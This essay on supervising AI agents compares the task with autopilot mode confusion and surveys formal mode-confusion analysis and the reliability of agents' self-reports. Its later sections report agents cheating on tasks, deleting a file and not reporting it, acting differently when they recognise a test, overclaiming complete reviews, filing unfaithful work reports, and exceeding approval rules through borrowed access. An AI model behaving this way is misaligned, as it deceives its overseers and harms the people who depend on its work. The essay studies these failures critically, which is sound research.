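The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and divided them into two equal groups. One group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model generates suggestions and the software filters them before showing any. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

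The second group understood the mechanism better and found the assistant easier to use. But relative to the length of their letters, they accepted more of the faulty suggestions, and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers had predicted that they would catch more of the mistakes. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted overall or how much they edited them. Their letters also did not differ in relevance, flow or tone.

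Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. This is possible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Their trial run with eight people had the opposite result. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the group that got the fuller explanation, and in 22% of those accepted by the other group. In the main study, only 10 of the 24 people in the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but the check they describe did not cover the total number of errors in the letters, which includes mistakes the writers made themselves.

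The explanation may also have been the wrong kind. The researchers' list of what the video covered omits the step that planted the mistakes. Someone who learns that software filters the suggestions might reasonably expect fewer errors. Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that pilots need to know where their automation gets its information, what it controls and what its goal is, but do not need to understand its engineering. By the same reasoning, a writer would gain more from being told that two in five suggestions contain a mistake than from five extra minutes on language models.

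A model's own explanations may be more useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease, makes its other answers easier to predict. The explanations did help, and those written for the user helped more than the model's raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. However, the predictor in these tests was another language model, which can read thousands of explanations equally closely. A human supervisor probably won't, judging by the people who clicked through fifty permission prompts.

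### Predicting odds instead of an answer

Sarter and Woods could mark each pilot's answer because a 737's autothrottle follows fixed rules. At 40 knots it will push the levers forward again every time. An agent may respond to the same request in several ways, even with identical settings. Asked to fix the postcode problem, it might correct one line, rewrite the whole page, or switch off the postcode check. The shop owner can't predict which will happen, but can try to judge how likely each one is.

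A single run cannot show whether such a judgement was right. If the owner gives the agent a 90% chance of success and it fails, the estimate may still have been right. Checking requires collecting many predictions and seeing whether the agent succeeded in about 90% of the cases where the owner said 90%. An agent version of the twenty-pilot experiment would therefore need many runs for each question, and the answers could change whenever the company updated the model.

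The owner may want to predict whether agents are good at this kind of task or whether *this* run is going wrong, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers often mix the two when they test failure predictors. They pool runs of many tasks and calculate AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

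Suppose the shop owner's agent succeeds at 90% of text changes and 10% of database repairs, and does equal numbers of each. The owner uses a simple rule, which is to expect text changes to succeed and database repairs to fail. Now pick one successful run and one failed run at random:

- The success is a text change and the failure is a database repair 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the rule ranks them correctly.
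- Both are the same kind of task 18% of the time, so the rule cannot separate them and gets half credit.
- The rule ranks them the wrong way round the remaining 1% of the time.

The score is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which looks excellent even though the rule can't identify the one database repair in ten that will work. It also doesn't help an owner who is watching a repair decide when to press stop.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a predictor that scores 0.841 on a standard set of software problems using only information available before the agent starts. Systems that watch the agent at work score in the same range. A predictor that uses only advance information is useful for deciding whether to give an agent a task, but a supervisor deciding whether to stop the agent partway through needs to know whether the current run is failing.

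*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how often each model wins on a given type of task before they choose one. The method sorts requests into 30 types and calculates win rates from people's comparisons of two models' answers. Users would also see a warning for types of task where people often declare a tie. Knowing the type of task improved predictions of which answer people would prefer, but Gu did not test whether the display helps anyone delegate better. Because the win rates measure what people liked, a model could have a high win rate on a type of task that it usually fails, as the satisfied raters in *GAUGE* suggest.

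Rare behaviour is also hard to learn about from experience. If an agent does something destructive in 1% of runs, about 60% of users won't see it in their first 50 runs (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). They will have good reason to think the agent is safe, just as a pilot who has never had to abandon a take-off has no reason to doubt their beliefs about the autothrottle. But an instructor can correct the pilot in one simulator session, by setting up an abandoned take-off and letting the levers move. An instructor would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of showing a user the agent's mistake even once.

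Questions about the harness do have fixed answers, so researchers could test users on them as Sarter and Woods tested pilots. For example, they could ask whether the shop owner's old rule for Python scripts applies again after a switch from auto mode to Manual. It does, and it would be useful to know how many people who supervise agents every day would answer correctly.

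## Can the modes of a learned system be listed?

Anyone with the specification of a 737's autothrottle can list its modes, because engineers wrote them down. Starting in the 1990s, researchers used such specifications to search for likely mode confusion on paper or by computer, instead of waiting for a pilot to encounter it. The same search would work on most of an agent's harness, but not on the language model inside, because nobody wrote the model's rules or knows which differences between two contexts matter. Researchers can measure some of a model's tendencies, but so far the measurements are more useful for choosing a model than for monitoring one as it works.

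### Running two machines side by side

The search starts with a description of the automation as a finite state machine. This has a finite set of states S, a finite set of inputs I, and a transition rule δ: S × I → S that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. For example, a lamp with a push button has two states, on and off, and one input, a press, which switches the lamp from either state to the other.

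An airliner's automation has several parts, each with its own modes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) therefore describes the status of such a system as a vector, a list of the modes active in all its parts at a given moment.

A researcher can write down a user's beliefs about the machine in the same way, usually with fewer states or simpler rules. A computer then feeds the same inputs to both models and records the pair of states they are in. It begins with a pair that agree, tries every input from that pair and from each new pair it finds, and stops when no new pairs appear. Whenever the two models disagree, it reports the pair and the inputs that led there.

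The mode change behind the Bangalore crash makes a small example. Suppose an autopilot has only three states: climb, altitude capture (levelling off at the target) and open descent. This is its transition rule:

| Present state | Aircraft nears its target altitude | Pilot selects a lower altitude | Pilot orders a descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Capture | Climb | Open descent |
| Capture | Capture | **Open descent** | Open descent |
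| Open descent | Capture | Open descent | Open descent |

Selecting a lower altitude changes the mode only during capture. The pilot believes that it never does, so the pilot's model has "capture" in the bold cell and is otherwise the same. Two inputs are enough to separate them:

| Step | Input | Machine | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Climb | Climb |
| 1 | Aircraft nears its target altitude | Capture | Capture |
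| 2 | Pilot selects a lower altitude | Open descent | Capture |

After step 2 the engines go to idle, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off. If the pilot had selected the lower altitude one step earlier, both machines would have stayed in climb.

Two machines with three states each can form nine pairs, but only four can occur here, the three in which they agree and the one above. A reader can therefore check all twelve combinations of pair and input by hand. One combination helps to explain why a wrong belief can last. If the machine is in open descent while the pilot's model is in capture, the machine also enters capture when the aircraft nears its new target. The two then agree, and a pilot who was busy in the meantime may never learn that they had disagreed.

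A designer can remove the mismatch by changing the bold cell to "capture", roughly as Airbus did, or an airline can teach its pilots the rule.

### From a cruise control to an autopilot

Asaf Degani worked on ways to diagram people and machines as one system of states, partly because of a fright in a car. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy night, then pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp, and when his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car into an empty intersection.

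Andre and Degani concluded that a driver needs three things to anticipate what a machine will do: a correct model of its states and transitions, awareness of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to know the present state. With this cruise control, better training could not have provided the third, because the controls looked the same whether the system was only switched on or was waiting to resume a set speed.

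Nancy Leveson's group looked for design features that tend to cause trouble. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list six:

- ambiguous interfaces
- inconsistent behaviour
- mode changes without a command
- too little feedback
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects.

They applied the approach to a flight management system modelled loosely on the MD-11's. In their version, an aircraft that descended too fast would level off automatically until it slowed, with no change in the mode annunciation. Leveson's group still works on the problem, and *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a general hazard analysis method to it.

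Leveson and Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, had also analyzed by hand an incident that Palmer observed in an MD-88 simulator. The crew were climbing to 5,000 feet. Just above 4,000 feet the autopilot began to capture that altitude, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The adjustment would have been harmless a moment earlier, but now it cancelled the capture. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500.

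John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, automated the search. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), he modelled the pilot as holding one belief, that the autopilot would capture the selected altitude unless the pilot cancelled the capture. A program checked this belief against the autopilot's logic and found the sequence from the simulator in 0.24 seconds.

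The program was more useful for checking the repair. Leveson and Palmer had suggested two changes to the autopilot and warned that these might have other effects. When Rushby made the changes, the program found a new disagreement that Leveson and Palmer had not reported from their check by hand. Rushby fixed it, then found and fixed a third. The final version had seven reachable states, and the pilot's belief was correct in all of them.

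Rushby also made the imaginary pilot forgetful by adding a rule, named "whoops", that could at any moment flip the pilot's belief about whether the capture was armed. The program found many disagreements. Most disappeared when Rushby added a light that showed the true state and had the pilot check it before every action, and the rest did not affect what the pilot did next.

The method's weak point is that researchers have to guess a pilot's beliefs because they can't inspect them. To improve these guesses, Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, proposed in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998) that gaps in pilots' knowledge could be predicted from the complexity of the rules. For example, the 737 has a separate rule for abandoning a take-off at low speed, which a pilot can follow only by remembering to check the speed first. Javaux also thought that transitions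 pilots rarely encounter drop out of their mental models.

Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000) combined the two approaches in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* to study a problem that A320 crews had met several times in airline service. A crew descending steeply towards the runway sets the target altitude to the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. If they then lower the flaps too early, the aircraft is above the speed limit for flaps. To protect the flaps, the automation leaves vertical speed mode and chooses a new mode based on the target altitude. Because that altitude is above the aircraft, the aircraft starts to climb. A search for cases in which a descending aircraft switches to a climb mode found this one.

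Crow and colleagues, like Rushby, already knew the answer when they searched, so their result is weaker evidence than finding an unknown fault would be. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) is a partial exception. It analysed a realistic but fictional specification and found several things the specification's writers had overlooked. One concerned hidden modes, which Joshi and colleagues define as modes that change how a system responds to inputs but do not appear on the display. Pressing one pilot's flight director switch turned off the mode labels only if the other pilot's flight director was also off, and only the other pilot's screen showed whether it was. Joshi and colleagues thought this probably caused little confusion, but at Bangalore, on a different aircraft, the second flight director kept the engines at idle.

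### Why the search fails on a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, which is short for an agent. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but if only one in 10^4,000 made sense, 10^1,000 would remain. That is far more than the tens of millions of states, or a little over 10^7, that Rushby considered routine to search.

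This number would not matter much if researchers could sort contexts into a few groups that a model treats alike. Rushby simplified an aircraft's altitude in this way, although it too can take a huge number of values. He needed only to know whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, because the mode logic used no other information about altitude.

People wrote the autopilot's transition rule, so an engineer who wants to know how an aircraft enters open descent can look for every line of the specification that selects that mode. A language model also has a transition rule, because its parameters fix the probability of every next token, but training produced that rule. Nothing in the parameters corresponds to a line that selects a "hasty" mode, so nobody can list the conditions for entering it or say which details of a context are safe to ignore.

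Details that look minor can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Without a warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. With the strictest warning, they cheated in 8.5%, but in four models a stricter warning increased cheating. A researcher who had grouped these contexts as "the same task, with a reminder to be honest" would have predicted the wrong change for those four.

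The result for the four models is uncertain, however, because the study ran each combination of model, task and instructions only once, for a total of 1,518 runs. A single extra case of cheating therefore raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points, and some of the apparent increases may be due to chance. The overall fall is based on 506 runs for each version and is much too large to be due to chance.

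Random sampling also complicates the search. Most products choose each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of appearing. A program that looked for any possible disagreement with the user's expectations would then report nearly everything. The shop owner needs to know how likely the agent is to delete the customer records, because it is almost always possible that it could.

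Computer scientists have search methods for machines that behave randomly, but these methods require a manageable set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, so researchers would still have to sort contexts into groups. A model with a maximum context length is, strictly speaking, a finite machine, so its states could be listed in principle. In practice, no increase in computing speed will make it possible to list a number of states like 10^5,000.

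### Drift has no moment to announce

Even a perfect set of groups would leave out gradual changes such as behavioural drift, in which a model's behaviour shifts over a long conversation while its settings stay the same. For example, if an agent skips a small check and nobody objects, later steps start from a context in which skipping checks is normal.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measured one kind of drift inside three openly available models, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual helpful character in conversations about coding, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. This is mildly good news for people who supervise coding agents, but the drift measured was in the model's character, and an agent could become careless about checks while sounding the same as it did at the start.

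Suppose that at the start of a session, the shop owner's agent has a 98% chance of showing a price change before making it, and that this chance falls by 0.2 percentage points with every turn. After 65 turns it is 85%, and after 140 turns it is 70%. The owner would want to know about this fall, but no single turn makes much difference. A designer could announce a new mode at 85%, but the agent on turn 66 is hardly different from the agent on turn 65.

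Nobody could see that step happen either. The owner sees only whether the agent showed the change this time. A researcher could copy the session at both turns and run the next step many times from each copy, but telling an 85% chance from an 84.8% chance with reasonable confidence would take about 250,000 runs of each.

Aircraft have quantities that change gradually too, and designers set thresholds for them. A crew gets a warning when speed falls below a certain value, although being one knot above or below it makes little difference. This works because the aircraft measures its speed and engineers know roughly the speed at which the wings stall. For a drifting agent, a designer would need something to measure and a reason to choose one threshold over another. Compaction is easier, since the harness does it at a definite moment and could display a notice.

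### Looking inside the model

While a model processes text, its internal activity at each point can be written as a list of thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used these numbers to measure character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They ran a model with instructions to be sycophantic and again with instructions not to be, then averaged its activity in each case. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a direction, and the further the model's activity lies along it, the more sycophantic the next answer is likely to be.

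This method gives a reading before the model has written its answer, which makes it the closest thing researchers have to a cockpit gauge for a model's character. For three traits in two small models, the readings correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the trait showed in the answer. The *Neural Transparency* experiment used the same kind of reading to check people's predictions about a chatbot.

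But most of that correlation came from the difference between instructions that demanded a trait and instructions that forbade it, and the correlation was weaker among instructions of the same kind. The gauge is therefore good at detecting changes the user could have read in the instructions, but less reliable for the subtle changes a supervisor would most like to know about.

The method also measures only the traits that somebody has thought to name. Leveson's six features have the same limitation, but an engineer can also search the whole specification for surprises not on the list. For now, most supervisors could not use the method because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI do not give their customers.

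A trait that an AI agent shows in one task may not carry over to another. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training that makes an agent candid about mistakes in conversation might therefore do little for its candour in a long coding task. "Honest" would then be a poor name for a mode, because it would leave out the contexts in which it applies. People tend to expect honesty to carry over, since someone who is honest about one thing is usually honest about others.

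### Does the model act differently in a test?

Some researchers have tested for one hidden mode, in which a model has classified its situation as a test. In 2025, Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests often included statements that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour in those tests hard to interpret. The researchers found internal directions associated with recognising a test, weakened them, and repeated some of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often in some of them, though it still compared well with earlier Claude models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, begins with this work as an influential example.

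If a model acts differently when it has concluded that it is being tested, that conclusion is a hidden mode by Joshi and colleagues' definition, because it changes how the system responds and no display shows it. The experiment is unusually good evidence for such a mode, since the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. However, weakening a direction may have disturbed other things in the model, and that could explain some of the misbehaviour.

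For someone supervising an agent, the finding is mainly a reason to treat published test results as optimistic. It does not tell the shop owner what the agent has concluded this afternoon, and the owner cannot count on an honest answer from the agent. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

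### Measuring how often

The third substitute for a list of modes ignores the cause and counts the behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
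|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes more than fooling a scoring program. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. An owner choosing between these agents would learn a lot from the table. Differences this large would probably remain on slightly different tasks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

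An average is much less informative about any one run. A rate of 4% could mean that an agent cheats in one run in 25 regardless of the task, or that it cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a supervisor could learn to avoid that kind of task or watch it closely, much as a pilot learns to be careful with open descent near the ground. In the first case, the supervisor could learn only the rate. Results for each scenario would help distinguish the two.

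Rates also depend on test conditions, as the fall from 33.0% to 8.5% in Kouremetis's study shows. The same study mentions that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it checked from a set of cybersecurity tasks. The two audits counted different runs, so both figures could be correct, but a supervisor who knew only one would judge the risk very differently from a supervisor who knew only the other.

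It is unclear how far these rates apply to more serious work. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the argument that small lapses predict large ones. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, offers some support. It mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Lindsey's remarks suggest that good behaviour may not spread as readily. If both are right, a high cheating rate is stronger evidence of bad behaviour in serious work than a low rate is of good behaviour.

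### How complete does a list have to be?

In fairness, language models should be compared with real aircraft, whose pilots did not know every rule. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans. Pilots' training could leave out many of the rules for switching between them, as it did on the MD-11. In a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, cited by Joshi and colleagues, 73% said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode, but nearly all their flights ended safely.

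Rodriguez and colleagues remark that even designers often do not completely understand what their automation can do. Joshi and colleagues began with 19 known ways into a mode called ROLL, which takes over when another mode ends, and their search found two more. None of the 21 was surprising afterwards, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all without the search.

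Written modes can also have missing or misleading labels. On the 737 that Javaux studied, the display never showed the name of level change mode, so pilots had to infer the mode from two other labels. When the aircraft levelled off at an intermediate altitude during a programmed climb or descent, the display showed "ALT HOLD", the name of a different mode, although the programmed mode was still active.

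Pilots managed with simplified groups of behaviour, and Javaux tried to find out how simple those could safely be. He asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to rate how important for safety it was to know each condition in the A340's 268 possible mode transitions, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Conditions rated below 2.5 could be left out. For engaging both autopilots at once, this reduced nine conditions to five. A pilot could safely forget the limits on pitch and bank, for example, but not those on speed.

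A supervisor of agents may need even less. The shop owner could use a few rough groups of tasks, such as those the agent usually finishes, those where it tends to do more than it was asked, and those that involve customer records. Measured rates can support these groups without a list of modes. If an agent causes no damage in 3,000 runs of one kind of task, the owner can be about 95% confident that it causes damage in fewer than one run in 1,000, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

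I would not dismiss this argument, but the A320 that climbed when its crew expected it to descend shows what can go wrong.

Crow and colleagues point out that the experts' method is likely to miss such cases because experts rely on incidents they remember. An engineer can find the omission in an aircraft by checking the simplified model against the full logic, but the owner of a language model can only collect more runs and hope that they resemble the next one. The figure of one in 1,000 holds only while the tasks stay similar, the company does not change the model, and the model acts in use as it did in the test.

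The counter-case is stronger for the harness, because programmers wrote it and a computer can search most of it. Its permission modes, rules and prompts form a finite state machine. The model and the classifier do not, but a search can assume that the model may request any action at any time and that the classifier may allow or block it. These assumptions cover everything the real system can do and more, so a problem that cannot occur under them cannot occur in the real system. Rushby used the same shortcut when he let his imaginary aircraft move in physically impossible ways.

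Such a search would quickly find some of Claude Code's documented surprises. If the user's mental model includes the rule "no edits in plan mode", the program would find that a session started with bypass mode available breaks that rule as soon as Claude requests an edit. To find the surprise involving the shop owner's rule for Python scripts, the search must also include the possibility that the owner has forgotten the rule, which Rushby's "whoops" rule adds.

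A search like this could show that no request from the model can change a price file without the owner's approval, if the harness recognises every way of changing the file. A script that changes it indirectly might get past a rule that names only the usual command. The search also cannot show whether a price the owner has approved is right.

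## How else does supervising an agent differ from flying?

An airline pilot has a qualification for the particular type of aircraft, a second pilot alongside, and written procedures that both have learned. The shop owner has none of these and may have several agents running at once. Most of these differences make the cockpit findings more worrying for agents. Unlike an autopilot, an agent can explain itself, but its explanations are often wrong, which limits how much they help. Agents also guess what people want, which replaces one of the pilots' mistakes with the opposite one.

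### What 695 incidents record

The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied came from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot", which returned 979 records. After removing 29 duplicates, they excluded 135 records that did not involve an agent, 52 in which no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people around it.

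To estimate how many relevant incidents the search had missed, they screened 280 of the other 2,775 records and found 23. At that rate, all 2,775 would contain about 230, so the 695 are probably three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 "failure modes". These are kinds of failure, not modes of a system. They also coded each incident by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each thing the agent produced. In the 242 high-autonomy cases the agent took the lead, and the person delegated, approved or watched. One incident can count towards several rows:

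| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed attempt to stop or hand over | 25 | 17 | 42 |
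| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Authority extends beyond its purpose | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 54 |

Limited visibility means that users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next, which is close to a lack of mode awareness. It has the lowest count of the twelve failures in the table, but Wang and colleagues warn that the counts reflect what was publicly documented, not how often each failure happens, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The low count therefore doesn't show that the cockpit researchers' main concern hardly matters for agents.

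Public records probably undercount the visibility category most, because people can't report an agent's action if they never learn of it. If a user was wrong about a permission setting, the news story will usually be about what the agent deleted rather than the user's mistake.

The study also defines "agent" broadly, counting chatbots, voice assistants, an image editor and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the low-autonomy cases did not involve a language model using tools. The high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from that of newer technology.

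### Pilots train and most users don't

Wang and colleagues cite the work on mode error and automation surprise but think it applies only partly to agents. It concerned "trained operators of fixed-function automation", whereas agents' users are ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. They add that the older research dealt with trouble an operator could fix by rereading a display, not with actions already taken on someone's files or accounts. This second point is weak, because rereading a display can't reverse a descent that has already gone too far, as happened at Bangalore.

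Pilots are trained on the aircraft they fly, while most people who direct an agent have taken no course, and this difference makes the cockpit lesson stronger. All twenty pilots in the 737 simulator had finished or nearly finished a course on that aircraft, yet thirteen still did not understand how its autothrottle behaves during take-off. People who direct agents probably have wider gaps in their understanding. They are also less likely to discover those gaps, because they are not tested regularly as airline pilots are.

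Many users need to know much less than a pilot. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a copy of a spreadsheet can safely know almost nothing about the harness. Their training would also go out of date sooner than a pilot's. A course on Claude Code in July 2026 would have taught a default permission mode that Anthropic began to replace in August.

### Shared procedures and private habits

Airline procedures set out which pilot makes an entry in the automation, which one checks it and what they say aloud, so each can notice when the other skips a step. This doesn't always work. The check pilot's remarks did not prevent the crash at Bangalore, but he was there and knew what should have happened.

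Agent users mostly follow their own habits. One person approves every command, while another starts each session in bypass mode. A colleague who takes over the work may find a rule that lets Python scripts run, but can't tell whether someone chose it recently or forgot about it long ago.

Companies have shared procedures for changing software, but these may not have been designed for agents. Amazon's Kiro agent got past the two-person approval rule because it was using an engineer's elevated access, which Amazon had granted for that engineer's own job. According to Wang and colleagues, the incident was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

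Shared procedures also make it easier to learn from other people's mistakes. NASA could compare 313 reports of late approach changes because the pilots who wrote them did much the same job and described it in the same terms. The records on agents are far less consistent. Wang and colleagues found 30 incidents with "agent" in the title across the two databases, and only six appeared in both. Neither database records how many actions the agent had taken since a person was last involved, or whether anyone could have undone the result.

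The lack of common procedures is another reason to expect trouble with agents, but it also makes the rates measured in cockpits harder to apply. Those rates come from pilots, who use similar equipment in similar ways, and there is little reason to expect the same rates among agent users, whose habits vary so much.

### One aircraft and many agents

An airliner has two supervisors for one aircraft. With agents the ratio is often reversed, as with Nuro's overnight research agents.

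Suppose the shop owner has ten agents running, and each needs attention in one ten-minute period out of ten. If these periods fall at random, at least one agent will need the owner in about 65% of periods (1 − 0.9^10), and two or more will in about 26%. In practice the demands may bunch more, because a change such as Anthropic's lower default effort affects every session that uses the default.

The agents can also be in different modes. An owner with one agent in plan mode and another in auto mode may press keys meant for one agent in the other's window.

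Cockpit automation has several interacting parts too, but they are the same on every flight. An agent can add parts during a task by starting subagents, which each do some of the work and report back. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks and let them decide whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 apparently uses them only when told to.

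When an agent delegates to subagents, its owner is supervising an agent that is supposed to be supervising others. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Wang and colleagues expect confusion about who is doing what, and where information came from, to recur at each delegation.

Nobody could fly ten aircraft at once, but an owner can review ten agents one at a time if they pause for approval. The number of agents matters much more when they don't pause, because an owner who is reading one agent's output isn't watching the other nine.

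### Automation that can explain itself

Researchers have long complained that automation gives too little sign of what it is doing. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation as especially dangerous when it acts on a false picture of its situation, has the authority to act without approval, and shows the people in charge very little of either.

Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS lowered the nose whenever a single sensor indicated that it was too high, so false readings from that sensor made MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. It could start again five seconds after it stopped. Boeing had not named MCAS in the manuals or the training, so the first crew did not know it existed. By the second crash, pilots had a procedure for switching it off, but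 this left the crew with only the manual trim wheel, which was not enough to recover from the dive. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

If a display had shown that MCAS was lowering the nose because it measured the nose as too high, the first crew could have checked this against their other instruments. An agent can explain any of its actions in plain English whenever the user asks. Silence should therefore be much less of a problem with agents, as long as their reports about themselves are true.

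An agent's report of its own work is often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Of another 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

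In one such session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it contained a single bad claim, and an unsupported claim can still turn out to be true, so 37% is not the share of work that failed. Sorting out a disputed claim took moderate effort, averaging 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of agent time, but these figures cover only cases in which the user had noticed a problem.

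The evidence needed to catch a false claim is often in the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, while a detector built around the common patterns scored about 93%. The shop owner, who can't read code, has the same record but would struggle to use it.

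Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents had read the files they were asked to review, which is easier to verify. The tasks included vetting mathematical proofs and checking a payments service before release. All the files fitted within each model's context, and the agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

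Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Their final reports then divided as follows:

| What the report conveyed about the unread files | Runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 |
| Admitted the gap | 152 |

Therefore, 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 was the best model by this measure, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

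An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built and improved other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%, but for now it seems sensible to believe an agent that reports failure and to check one that reports success.

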